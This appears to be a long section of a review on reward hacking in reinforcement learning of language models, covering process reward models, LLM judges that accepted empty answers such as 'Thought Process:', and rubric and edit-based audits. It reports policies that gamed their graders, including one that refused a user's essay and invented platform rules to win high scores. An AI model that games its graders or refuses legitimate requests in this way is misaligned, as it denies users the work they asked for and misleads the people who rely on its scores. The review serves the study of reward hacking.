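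The two rephrasing results for Skywork come from different models, so comparing them doesn't establish that training produces a sensitivity to style where none existed. Rephrasing lowered scores from the 7-billion-parameter model by 0.02 on fixed data, and scores from the 1.5-billion-parameter model by 0.169 on the trained policy's solutions. The search for inflating text found large differences between these two models, so the smaller one might also have been sensitive to rephrasing on fixed data. Researchers would have to run both measurements on the same model to settle the question.

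### Thirty problems and a weak policy

AIME has 30 problems a year, so a peak of 3–4% means the policy solved about one. If it solved exactly one of 30, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate on similar problems runs from 0.1% to 17%. Accuracy this low also has almost no room to fall. The Skywork run therefore shows a proxy reward rising without any visible benefit, but it can't show overoptimization.

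A more serious objection is that the policy may have been too weak to learn the task from any reward. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, measured how often all of a policy's sampled answers to a problem are wrong. For the same Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, all were wrong on 45.6% of the problems in MATH, a collection of school competition problems, and on 82.9% of those in the harder DAPO-MATH. After one epoch of GRPO with a reward for correct answers, the shares were still 39.9% and 78.2%. The policy learns nothing from such problems in this training. If a policy solves an AIME problem 1% of the time, all eight of its sampled answers will be wrong 92% of the time.

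Tiwari and colleagues report no control run that rewarded the policy for correct answers. Accuracy might have stayed near zero in that run too, in which case the flat curve would be better evidence about the policy than about Skywork. They also don't report the strength of any KL penalty, and a stronger one might have delayed the Qwen collapse. They don't report the other training settings or any repeats with different random seeds, and the results appear to come from a single run for each reward model.

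The claim that training on Skywork's scores fails to improve reasoning depends on the missing control. The Qwen result depends on it much less, because a score of 1.0 for a sentence that solves nothing is an error whatever the policy can do.

### Runs with easier problems and a point of comparison

Other researchers have since used process reward models to train policies on problems the policies can partly solve. Accuracy can then fall during training, and a collapse is more informative than accuracy that starts and stays near zero.

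*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports collapses with three further reward models. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which began at an accuracy of about 53%:

| Reward model | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after 30–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonFlux-PRM-1.5B | about 52.8% | 2.2% |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | about 52.8% | 0.0% |
| PURE-PRM-7B | 53.1% | 0.0% |

The run with PURE-PRM-7B first rose to 55.2% at step 20, so a trial that stopped there would have passed the reward model. The same policy was able to improve more than this, since it reached 64.4% with the paper's own training method, which uses neither a reward model nor correct answers, and was still at 63.7% at the end. However, the reward models were baselines in this comparison, and researchers usually spend less effort tuning baselines than their own method.

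Agrawal (2026) argues in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that these models learn to reward plausible writing because their training data contain too many steps labelled as correct. To correct this, Agrawal takes wrong steps that a reward model scored highly and uses them as negative examples in training. The aim is for the reward model to accept fewer wrong steps and for policies to learn better from it.

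Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining the process reward model's scores with a reward for correct answers. *VeriGate* describes a method that rewards correct answers when the sampled answers include both right and wrong ones, and uses the process reward model only when all of them are wrong. Agrawal and colleagues report that this raised average accuracy by about 20% for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters and 12% for one with 7 billion. In their comparison run, where the process reward model supplied the whole reward, its score rose while the rate of correct answers stayed flat. The reward model apparently contains useful information, but a policy can exploit it when nothing overrides its scores.

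Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, show that putting too much weight on step scores can harm a policy even without a learned reward model. They cut solutions into segments, sampled several continuations from each cut and counted how many reached the correct answer. A segment earned credit if it raised this success rate. With a low weight on this credit, the policy did about as well as one rewarded only for final answers, but with a high weight it did 12.4 points worse, averaged over eight pairs of runs. Accuracy fell from 25% to 12% during the high-weight training, although in a test on fixed batches of answers the updates still pointed in almost exactly the direction that should improve accuracy. Since the credit came from real correct answers, a collapse in training may be due to the weight or other settings rather than a reward model's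 bad judgements.

### Cases in which process rewards worked

Two studies report good results from training on process reward models. *Stop Summation*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, attributes reward hacking to the usual practice of summing the scores of all later steps. If each step scores 0.9, a five-step solution earns 4.5 and a ten-step solution earns 9, so the policy can raise its reward by adding steps that score well. The paper replaces the sum with the lowest later score. With this change, three language models reasoned about as well as they did when trained on correct answers.

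Using the lowest score removes the incentive to add steps, but a solution can still score well without making progress, as the Qwen collapse shows. Tiwari and colleagues were already using the lowest score when their policy stopped solving problems. PURE-PRM-7B, which collapsed in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, is the reward model used in the *Stop Summation* method. That method may need the rest of its training recipe to work, or it may fail with some policies.

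*ScalePRM* (2025) reports that a policy trained on scores from its process reward model was consistently more accurate than one trained on correct answers. The reward model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it scores the steps. The policy trained on its scores averaged 47.4% over six benchmarks and solved nine of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. A control policy rewarded by coin flip did not improve, so the gain can't come from additional training alone.

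The *ScalePRM* setup differed from the failed runs in several ways. Its policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was larger, specialised in mathematics, and had first been trained on 113,000 worked solutions in a fixed format of steps and answers. The reward can reinforce complete, correct solutions only when the policy produces them, so a policy that almost never solves an AIME problem can raise its score only by other means. The reward model was also of a different type. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which made the difference.

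Problem difficulty also matters. Agrawal and colleagues found that the Qwen model's scores separated correct from incorrect solutions reasonably well on MATH-500, but that many correct solutions on DAPO-MATH received low scores. Tiwari and colleagues tested their reward models on AIME, where the models are probably least accurate. A developer who plans to train on easier problems can't assume the same failure, but training runs on easier problems have also collapsed.

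A larger policy does not rule out the empty-opener problem either. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a milder form of it in Qwen2.5-7B. After reward hacking set in, the policy began correct derivations and left them unfinished, and these fragments received high scores. Some runs also rewarded correct answers on 10% of the data. In one case, with the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, hacking started earlier with this added reward than without it.

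Correct answers also have weaknesses as a reference measure. The answer-checking program of Singh and colleagues looked for a final answer in a marked box and, if it found none, accepted the last number in the text. Policies trained with this program gradually stopped boxing their answers. A stricter version that accepted only boxed answers prevented this without lowering accuracy. The change in format was harmless here, but in a stress test it could make accuracy appear to rise or fall because of format alone. A correct final answer also doesn't prove that the steps leading to it were sound, which is what a process reward model is supposed to judge.

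### A judge that accepted empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the empty opening sentence in a training run with a different kind of reward model. The run used a large language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as the judge. The judge received the question, the policy's response and the correct answer, and only had to decide whether the response matched the answer. This should be easier than scoring reasoning without an answer key.

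Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence shot up. When they gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of its responses contained only the words "Thought Process:". Another 3% were a promise to solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

The run's KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, was too weak to prevent this. By the formula in the theory section, moving entirely to an output with an initial probability of one in a million incurs a penalty of 0.01 × ln(1,000,000), or about 0.14 points of reward. If a correct verdict is worth 1 point, the move increases the net reward if it raises the judge's approval rate by more than about 14 percentage points. The researchers rescaled the rewards during training, so the exact threshold was different.

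A developer would almost certainly notice this collapse from the length of the responses alone. The policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained on Skywork's scores is more worrying because it kept writing full solutions, and only comparing them with the correct answers showed that they were wrong.

Zhao and colleagues then tested how many other judges accept empty responses. They submitted ten such responses, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and the word "Solution" in several languages, as answers to questions from five test sets. None of the ten answers a question, so every acceptance is a false positive. They also measured how well the judges agree with people on 500 ordinary responses, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

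| Judge | Agreement with people (kappa) | False positives, average | False positives, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B (repaired) | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Master-RM-32B (repaired) | 0.87 | 0.8% | 5.4% |

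Claude 4 Sonnet, a leading commercial model at the time, averaged 12.4%. Its worst case, the highest rate for any single response on any of the test sets, was 57.7%.

The judge in the collapsed run agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did and better than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family. But it accepted empty responses five times as often as the smaller model. The agreement test could not reveal this because all 500 of its responses were normal attempts at the questions, written by a language model. According to the theory, tests on fixed data will usually miss rare flaws like this one.

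Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the correct answer with their own solution instead of the policy's. To test this, they removed the question from the judge's instructions. The average false positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, so the explanation is at best incomplete. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five verdicts lowered the rate in some cases but raised it sharply in others, such as from 12.8% to 87.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K.

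### Repairing the judge

For the repair, Zhao and colleagues began with an existing dataset of 160,000 graded responses. They sampled 20,000 of its questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a full solution to each and kept only the first sentence, which typically restates the task, such as finding the mode and the median. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as incorrect, made sure that none of the ten test responses was among them, and added them to the dataset. Then they trained two language models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, to reproduce the labels.

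The resulting judges, called Master-RMs, accepted almost no empty responses. The smaller one also matched GPT-4o's agreement with people and reached 94.45% accuracy on VerifyBench, a public test for such judges, so the improvement did not come from rejecting more answers in general.

Other researchers had trained Multi-sub RM from the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the original 160,000 responses alone. That training reduced the average false positive rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, and the model also trained on the 20,000 fragments reached 0.1%. Most of the improvement in the average therefore came from specialised training as a judge. The fragments mainly improved the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. Even a small remaining rate can matter in training, because a policy may learn to produce whichever empty response the judge accepts most often.

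Zhao and colleagues call the repaired judges safe to use in reinforcement learning, but they do not describe a training run against either one. Their evidence for the repair consists of ten known responses and two kinds of benchmark, all fixed in advance. The original judge also looked reliable on ordinary responses until a policy was trained on its verdicts. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their fragments do not cover phrases at the end of a solution, such as claims to have checked the result. Training a new policy against a repaired judge would show whether the policy learns to solve the questions or finds another kind of response that the judge wrongly accepts.

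## Training runs checked by a stronger AI judge

Open-ended tasks such as medical questions and essays have no answer key, because good answers can differ in wording, length and emphasis. For stress tests on such tasks, researchers often use a second LLM judge as the reference measure, one stronger than the judge supplying the reward. Training against the stronger judge directly would usually be too expensive, because a training judge has to grade every answer the policy writes during training. The stronger judge only grades a sample at intervals. In an experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the stronger judge cost about 20 times as much as the training judge.

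### Judges with and without reasoning

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that reason before scoring are better training targets than judges that score immediately. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an openly available reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores. As in the simulations with gold reward models, they used the gold judge's scores as the measure of quality throughout.

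The non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores. GRPO training then rewarded them more the closer their scores came to the gold judge's.

The policies were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They trained for up to 1,200 steps on one judge's scores. During training, both that judge and the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

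Non-reasoning judges of every size led to overoptimization. Most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger training judges delayed the fall and raised the peak. KL penalties of four strengths, tried with the largest judge, did not prevent overoptimization.

The policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters also came close to the maximum score from their training judge, but their gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With a reasoning judge of 1.7 billion parameters, the gold score eventually declined.

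Agreement with the gold judge on 738 fixed examples did not predict these outcomes. The table shows this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with grading criteria from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
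| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

The judge with the highest agreement led to overoptimization, while one with nearly the lowest did not.

### High scores for refusing to answer

Liu and colleagues read the outputs of the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that it had stopped doing what users asked. When asked for a 350-word essay on the habits of successful people, it refused and claimed that platform rules forbade writing essays. It then added a line that imitated the end of the response, a note praising the refusal, and an invented set of rules that banned exactly what the user had requested. The gold judge treated the rules as real and gave the output a 9. The researchers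 inspected about 100 outputs and found the same strategy throughout.

The gold judge's instructions already marked where the output began and ended, and required it to rate any output designed to win a high score as very poor. The researchers added warnings about this pattern, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

The outputs also misled a different judge, GPT-4.1, which scores the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2 by comparing a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On the 250 creative writing prompts, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. On the 500 harder prompts, which include programming and mathematics, it scored 39.1%. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on the creative writing prompts and 86.2% on the harder ones. Its outputs added requirements that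 its own answer met to the user's request, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so this result doesn't show that the outputs would mislead judges from other developers. The policies trained from the two Qwen models did worse on the benchmark.

The Llama policy never received the gold judge's scores, yet it learned to exploit the gold judge's weaknesses. A likely reason is that its training judge had learned to imitate the gold judge. When the training judges had learned to reason without such imitation, the policies found tricks that the gold judge did not reward. Imitation may have passed on the gold judge's weaknesses along with its skill, so that a policy exploiting the training judge also exploited the gold judge. If so, developers who train a judge to imitate a stronger one should not use the stronger one as their reference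 measure.

This reward model would have passed a closed-loop stress test, since the proxy and reference curves both rose to the end. The reference measure had the same weakness as the proxy, and only reading the outputs revealed the problem. Liu and colleagues interpret the late acceleration as a sign that the policies had found an effective way to score highly. A sudden rise in the reference measure is therefore as good a reason to read the outputs as a fall is.

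### Two judges and four measurements

Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and a stronger model from another developer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the reference judge. Both graded with rubrics, lists of criteria written for each prompt. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

The policies were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, trained on medical or science questions. Every 20 steps, both judges graded the same answers to questions from outside the training data: 1,000 medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians, or 368 research questions. Yang and colleagues tracked four quantities:

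- **Gold score:** the stronger judge's score, which serves as the best available estimate of quality.
- **Proxy–gold gap:** the training judge's score minus the gold score.
- **Overclaim fraction:** the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects.
- **In-domain reward:** the training judge's score on the training questions, which shows whether a remedy for reward hacking merely slows down learning.

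The gap and the overclaim fraction differ when the stronger judge accepts some criteria that the training judge rejects. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. The training judge accepts the first nine, and the stronger judge accepts five of those and the tenth. The overclaim fraction is 40%, but the gap is only 30 points. This offsetting was small in these experiments, where criteria accepted only by the stronger judge made up at most 3.1% of all those graded at step 600.

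In the medical run with the largest policy, the training judge's score and the gold score both rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then declined while the training judge's score rose to 72%, and the gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. In the science run, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues left out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, so the policy could not rely on any one of them. With about half left out, the largest policy's average gold score over steps 400 to 600 rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Peak scores hardly changed in medicine and rose by about two points in science, so comparing only the best checkpoints would have missed most of the benefit. Nearly every setting had only one training run.

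### What a fixed bias cannot explain

Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge can neither create nor remove the divergence between the two curves. To check this, let *q<sub>t</sub>* be the true average quality of the policy's answers at step *t*, and let *b<sub>t</sub>*<sup>P</sup> and *b<sub>t</sub>*<sup>G</sup> be the amounts by which the training judge and the gold judge overrate them. The gap is then

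$$(q_t + b^P_t) - (q_t + b^G_t) = b^P_t - b^G_t.$$

True quality cancels out of the gap between the two scores, so the gap stays constant if both biases do. A growing gap means that at least one bias has changed. The claim is therefore correct, provided that scores stay away from the ends of the scale and "fixed" means that the judge overrates every answer by the same amount.

Real biases usually depend on the answer. Suppose a judge adds 10 points to any answer with a bulleted summary. If training raises the share of such answers from 10% to 90%, the judge's average overrating grows from 1 point to 9, even though the judge hasn't changed. If only the training judge has this preference, the gap between the two judges' scores grows by 8 points and the test detects the problem. If both judges have it, both scores rise by 8 points and the gap stays the same.

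The invented figures below show how a shared weakness can hide a fall in quality:

| Step | True quality | Overrating by both judges | Extra overrating by the training judge | Training judge's score | Gold score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 200 | 55 | 5 | 5 | 65 | 60 | 5 |
| 400 | 45 | 25 | 5 | 75 | 70 | 5 |

Between steps 200 and 400, quality falls by 10 points while both scores rise by 10, so the gap between them does not change. The Llama policy that learned to refuse is a real example.

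A bias of the gold judge can also cause a false alarm. If it gives bulleted lists lower scores and the policy starts using more of them, the gold score can fall even though the answers are no worse. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not cover biases that vary with the answers, so they also looked at the answers. Late in training, these were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, which makes a real decline the more likely explanation.

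### Weaknesses in the rubric

Choosing judges from different developers doesn't help if both follow the same flawed rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated errors in applying a rubric from gaps in the rubric itself. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge, and used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the reference measure.

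At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted since the previous checkpoint and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. The scores from gpt-oss-120b and the panel rose closely together, so a test based on those two curves would have passed gpt-oss-120b.

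Mahmoud and colleagues then had strong judges compare the answers without a rubric, and the judges preferred the untrained model's. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, reports that they did so on 78.4% of prompts. The judges rated the trained policy's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Every criterion in the training data had a positive weight, so an answer could score higher by including more content and lost no points for a false statement that no criterion covered. The judges used without a rubric could also be wrong, for instance if they prefer shorter answers regardless of quality.

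The two training judges also made similar kinds of errors in nearly the same proportions, although GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted about seven times as many criteria as gpt-oss-120b. For each judge, about a third of the errors came from accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, and another third came from crediting something the answer never stated. These counts include only errors that the panel caught, so they omit any that all five models share.

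*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a testbed called CHERRL, in which researchers give the training judge a known bias and observe how a policy learns to exploit it. Because they chose the bias, they know what to look for in the outputs, but the results may not apply to biases that nobody planted.

### Counting failures in answers about images

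In July 2026, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar test to models that answer questions about images. In the main task, the policy should answer harmless questions and refuse dangerous ones. The policies were Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, first trained on example answers. The proxy rewards were handwritten scoring rules instead of learned reward models, and a larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, supplied the reference measure. The study defines four metrics:

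- **Reward hacking rate:** the share of the trained policy's outputs that the larger model classifies as hacking, such as a stock refusal of a harmless question.
- **Newly rewarded failure rate:** the same share, but only among outputs to which the proxy reward gives a higher score than to the starting policy's output for the same question.
- **Reward-oracle gap:** the average change in quality from the starting policy to the trained one, as scored by the larger model from 0 to 10. Despite its name, it does not include the proxy reward, and a negative value means that quality fell.
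- **Worse rate:** the share of questions on which the trained policy's output gets a lower quality score than the starting policy's.

The first proxy reward depended on little more than whether the policy refused. Refusing a dangerous question earned 3 points and answering it lost 3, while answering a harmless question earned 1.5 and refusing it lost 1.5. Ignoring smaller terms such as a length penalty, refusing has the higher expected reward when the chance of danger exceeds one third. An uncertain policy therefore learns to refuse too often. The second proxy reward used smaller point values for refusals and added credit for words shared with a reference answer.

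| Policy size (parameters) | Hacking rate, first reward | Hacking rate, second reward | Reward-oracle gap, second reward | Worse rate, second reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | +0.21 | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | +0.48 | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | +0.01 | 41.7% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | +0.22 | 26.4% |

With the first reward, the reward-oracle gap was −0.98 for the smallest policy and −0.64 for the largest. The largest policy's outputs got worse on 54.9% of questions. With the second reward, average quality improved at every policy size, but at least a quarter of the outputs still got worse, which a stress test that measures only the average would miss.

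For the smallest and largest policies, the newly rewarded failure rate exceeded the reward hacking rate with both rewards. This shows that failures were more common among outputs whose reward had risen, but not that training created new failures, as Yao and colleagues conclude it did. If 30 of 100 outputs are hacking and 20 of those are among the 50 that gained reward, the reward hacking rate is 30% and the newly rewarded failure rate is 40%, even if the starting policy failed on the same 30 questions. To show that failures are new, researchers would also have to classify the starting policy's outputs.

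With 320 evaluation questions, the 42.6% rate has a margin of error of about 5 points. The policies, the judge and the model that wrote the reference answers all belong to the Qwen family, and the study reports no check against human ratings. In another experiment, on charts, Qwen3-VL-235B also supplied part of the training reward, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues attribute the drop to the more reliable reward, but a policy trained on a model's scores is also likely to score better when that model judges it.

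### When people have to rate the outputs

Human ratings are most valuable when both judges' scores rise, because the curves look the same whether the policy has really improved or is exploiting a weakness the judges share. They are also needed when two plausible reference measures disagree, as the judges with and without the rubric did.

AI judges can agree with people fairly well on ordinary outputs. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel members' verdicts with human graders' verdicts in medicine and science. The macro-F1 score, which is 100 for perfect agreement and gives acceptances and rejections equal weight, was between 79.4 and 81.3. Human graders agree with each other about as well. But agreement can be much lower on new material. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a judge whose instructions had been tuned on 15 cases matched human labels 80% of the time on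 those cases, but 51.9% on the full set of 54.

A judge that agrees well with people on new material may stop doing so once a policy trains against it. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, GPT-4o agreed closely with people on ordinary responses but still accepted many empty ones. People therefore need to rate outputs from late in the training run, when exploitation is likely to be most advanced. None of the three studies that tracked a stronger judge's scores during training reports such ratings, although Liu and colleagues read about 100 outputs themselves.

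A small sample is enough to find a trick that appears in most outputs. If raters read 100 randomly chosen outputs and find no trick, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all outputs contain one they would recognise. Detecting a small loss of quality takes a much larger sample. If people prefer the starting policy's answers 55% of the time, raters need about 800 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In medicine and science, raters also need enough expertise to notice a false claim in an answer that looks complete and well organised.

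## Cheaper tests that search for errors without full training

Testing a reward model by training a policy against it takes far more computation than scoring a fixed dataset. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues spent about 32 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) training a reward model with 8 billion parameters, and 192 training one policy against such a model (*Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, 2025). Several groups have therefore built tests that search for a reward model's errors without a full training run.

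The tests differ in how much the outputs they use depend on the reward model. Some use outputs that people prepared in advance, others select or search for outputs with high scores, and the most adaptive tests train a policy to find errors. A test can replace a trial run only if its results predict what an ordinary policy will do in training, and few of the studies checked this.

### Good answers with one flaw added

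The simplest tests start from a good answer and damage it in a known way. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, June 2026) introduced one such benchmark, RewardHackBench, which has 1,203 pairs of a good and a flawed answer in 13 categories. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two New York lawyers wrote or revised the questions and good answers. A language model then rewrote each good answer to add one flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat. The flawed answers are on average only 1% longer, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the results. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark.

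The table shows how often eight reward models gave the good answer the higher score, where guessing would yield 50%.

| Reward model | Parameters | Average | Worst category | Flaw in that category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 67.53% | 33.87% | False authority |
| InternLM2-reward | 1.8 billion | 70.01% | 45.65% | Off-topic answer |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 74.15% | 21.43% | Caveats removed |
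| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 82.83% | 65.67% | False authority |
| RM-Mistral | 7 billion | 71.04% | 43.48% | Polished but wrong |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 84.07% | 60.87% | False authority |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 8 billion | 71.77% | 40.00% | Caveats removed |
| InternLM2-reward | 20 billion | 79.94% | 61.43% | Broken reasoning |

Five of the eight reward models scored below 50% accuracy in at least one category. GRM-Llama-3.2 ranked every pair correctly in one category but usually preferred the flawed answer when the flaw was a missing caveat, scoring 21.43%. The categories on professional topics have only about 70 test pairs each, so that score has a margin of error of about 10 points, but it is still far below chance.

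These results identify errors but don't show whether a policy would exploit them. A policy trained against GRM-Llama-3.2 might learn to leave out caveats, or it might find a different change that raises the score more.

Liu and colleagues used the failures to repair the reward models. They took the pairs each model had ranked wrongly, identified the internal features that distinguished the flawed answers from the good ones, and reduced the influence of those features on the score. The share of correct rankings rose by 15 to 36 percentage points in the categories they targeted. They measured the improvement on fixed pairs, so a policy might still find other errors in the repaired models.

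### Edits that should not change the score

Another kind of test edits solutions without changing their correctness. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (June 2026) tested process reward models with three such edits: adding steps that restate earlier ones, reordering steps that don't depend on each other, and inserting confident words such as "clearly". They took up to five solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems, inserted an error into half of the solutions, and had 4,687 solutions left after removing invalid cases.

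The first column of numbers below shows how strongly each reward model's scores correlated with correctness before the edits. The other columns show how often an edit raised a solution's score by more than 10%.

| Reward model | Correlation with correctness | Steps added | Steps reordered | Confident words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
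| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 0.381 | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 0.100 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Adding steps inflated scores most easily for the reward model with the highest correlation. The model with the lowest correlation was the hardest to inflate, but its scores contained so little information about correctness that it would still be a poor choice. Robustness to edits and ordinary accuracy are therefore separate properties, and a developer needs a reward model that has both.

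Adding steps can work through simple arithmetic. If a reward model averages its step scores, and someone adds *m* steps with an average score of *r*<sub>new</sub> to a solution with *k* steps and an average of *r*<sub>old</sub>, the total changes by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}).$$

If a solution's five steps average 0.60, adding two restatements that score 0.90 each raises the average to 0.69 without improving the solution. Scoring the solution by its lowest step would not reward the addition, so the result of this test depends on how developers combine the step scores.

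The reordered solutions are the least reliable part of the test. In a sample of 500 edited solutions, human annotators judged 11.3% of the reorderings invalid, compared with 1.1% of the solutions with confident words. Some of the unchecked reorderings may also have broken the reasoning, which a good reward model should detect.

Shihab and colleagues describe their edits as deliberately simple, and they do not train a policy against any of the five reward models. Tiwari and colleagues did train a policy against one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and the policy ended up writing only an opening sentence. The edits showed that this reward model was easy to exploit by adding steps, but the policy exploited it by leaving steps out.

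### Statistical audits

A test with edited outputs also has to distinguish a systematic weakness from chance. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) does this by measuring how an edit changes a reward model's confidence in the better of two answers, calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula. If the better answer leads by 2 points, the confidence is 88%. If an edit shrinks the lead to 0.5 points, the confidence falls to 62%, but the ranking is still correct, so an accuracy score would not reflect the change.

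For each pair, they subtract the confidence after the edit from the confidence before it. The average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops is the effect size, which describes how severe the weakness is. To find out whether chance could explain the result, a program randomly reverses the signs of the drops many times and recalculates the test statistic, which is the effect size multiplied by the square root of the number of pairs. This works because, if the edit had no systematic effect, a drop would be as likely as a rise of the same size. If *c* out of *B* random versions reach at least the observed value, the p-value is

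$$p = \frac{c+1}{B+1}.$$

Suppose 100 pairs have an average drop of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The effect size is 0.33 and the test statistic is 3.3. If two of 999 random versions have a test statistic at least this large, the p-value is 0.003, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models with ten kinds of edit. Five changed the prompt, for example by adding typing errors or an irrelevant link, and five changed the answers, for example by replacing words with synonyms or translating them. This gave 260 tests on each set of questions, of which about 13 would appear significant at the 5% level by chance, so they adjusted the thresholds for the number of tests. On chat questions, 22 of the 26 reward models lost confidence significantly under at least one edit, and translation affected all 22.

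They also checked the audit against PPO training. They took the five reward models with the lowest risk on chat questions and the five with the highest, and trained two policies on each, one with ordinary prompts and the other with edited prompts and instructions to answer in the edited styles. GPT-4o then compared the two policies' answers. The higher a reward model's risk in the audit, the less often the policy trained on edited prompts won, with a Spearman correlation of −0.881.

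This correlation is probably stronger than it would be across all 26 reward models, because choosing only the extremes exaggerates a relationship. If risk and win rate follow a normal distribution, −0.88 among the five lowest and five highest corresponds to about −0.78 overall. More importantly, the win rate does not measure reward hacking. Both policies in each comparison trained against the same reward model, so if it ruined both equally, each would win about half the time and the reward model would look robust. The check shows only that the audit predicts how much the edits disrupt training.

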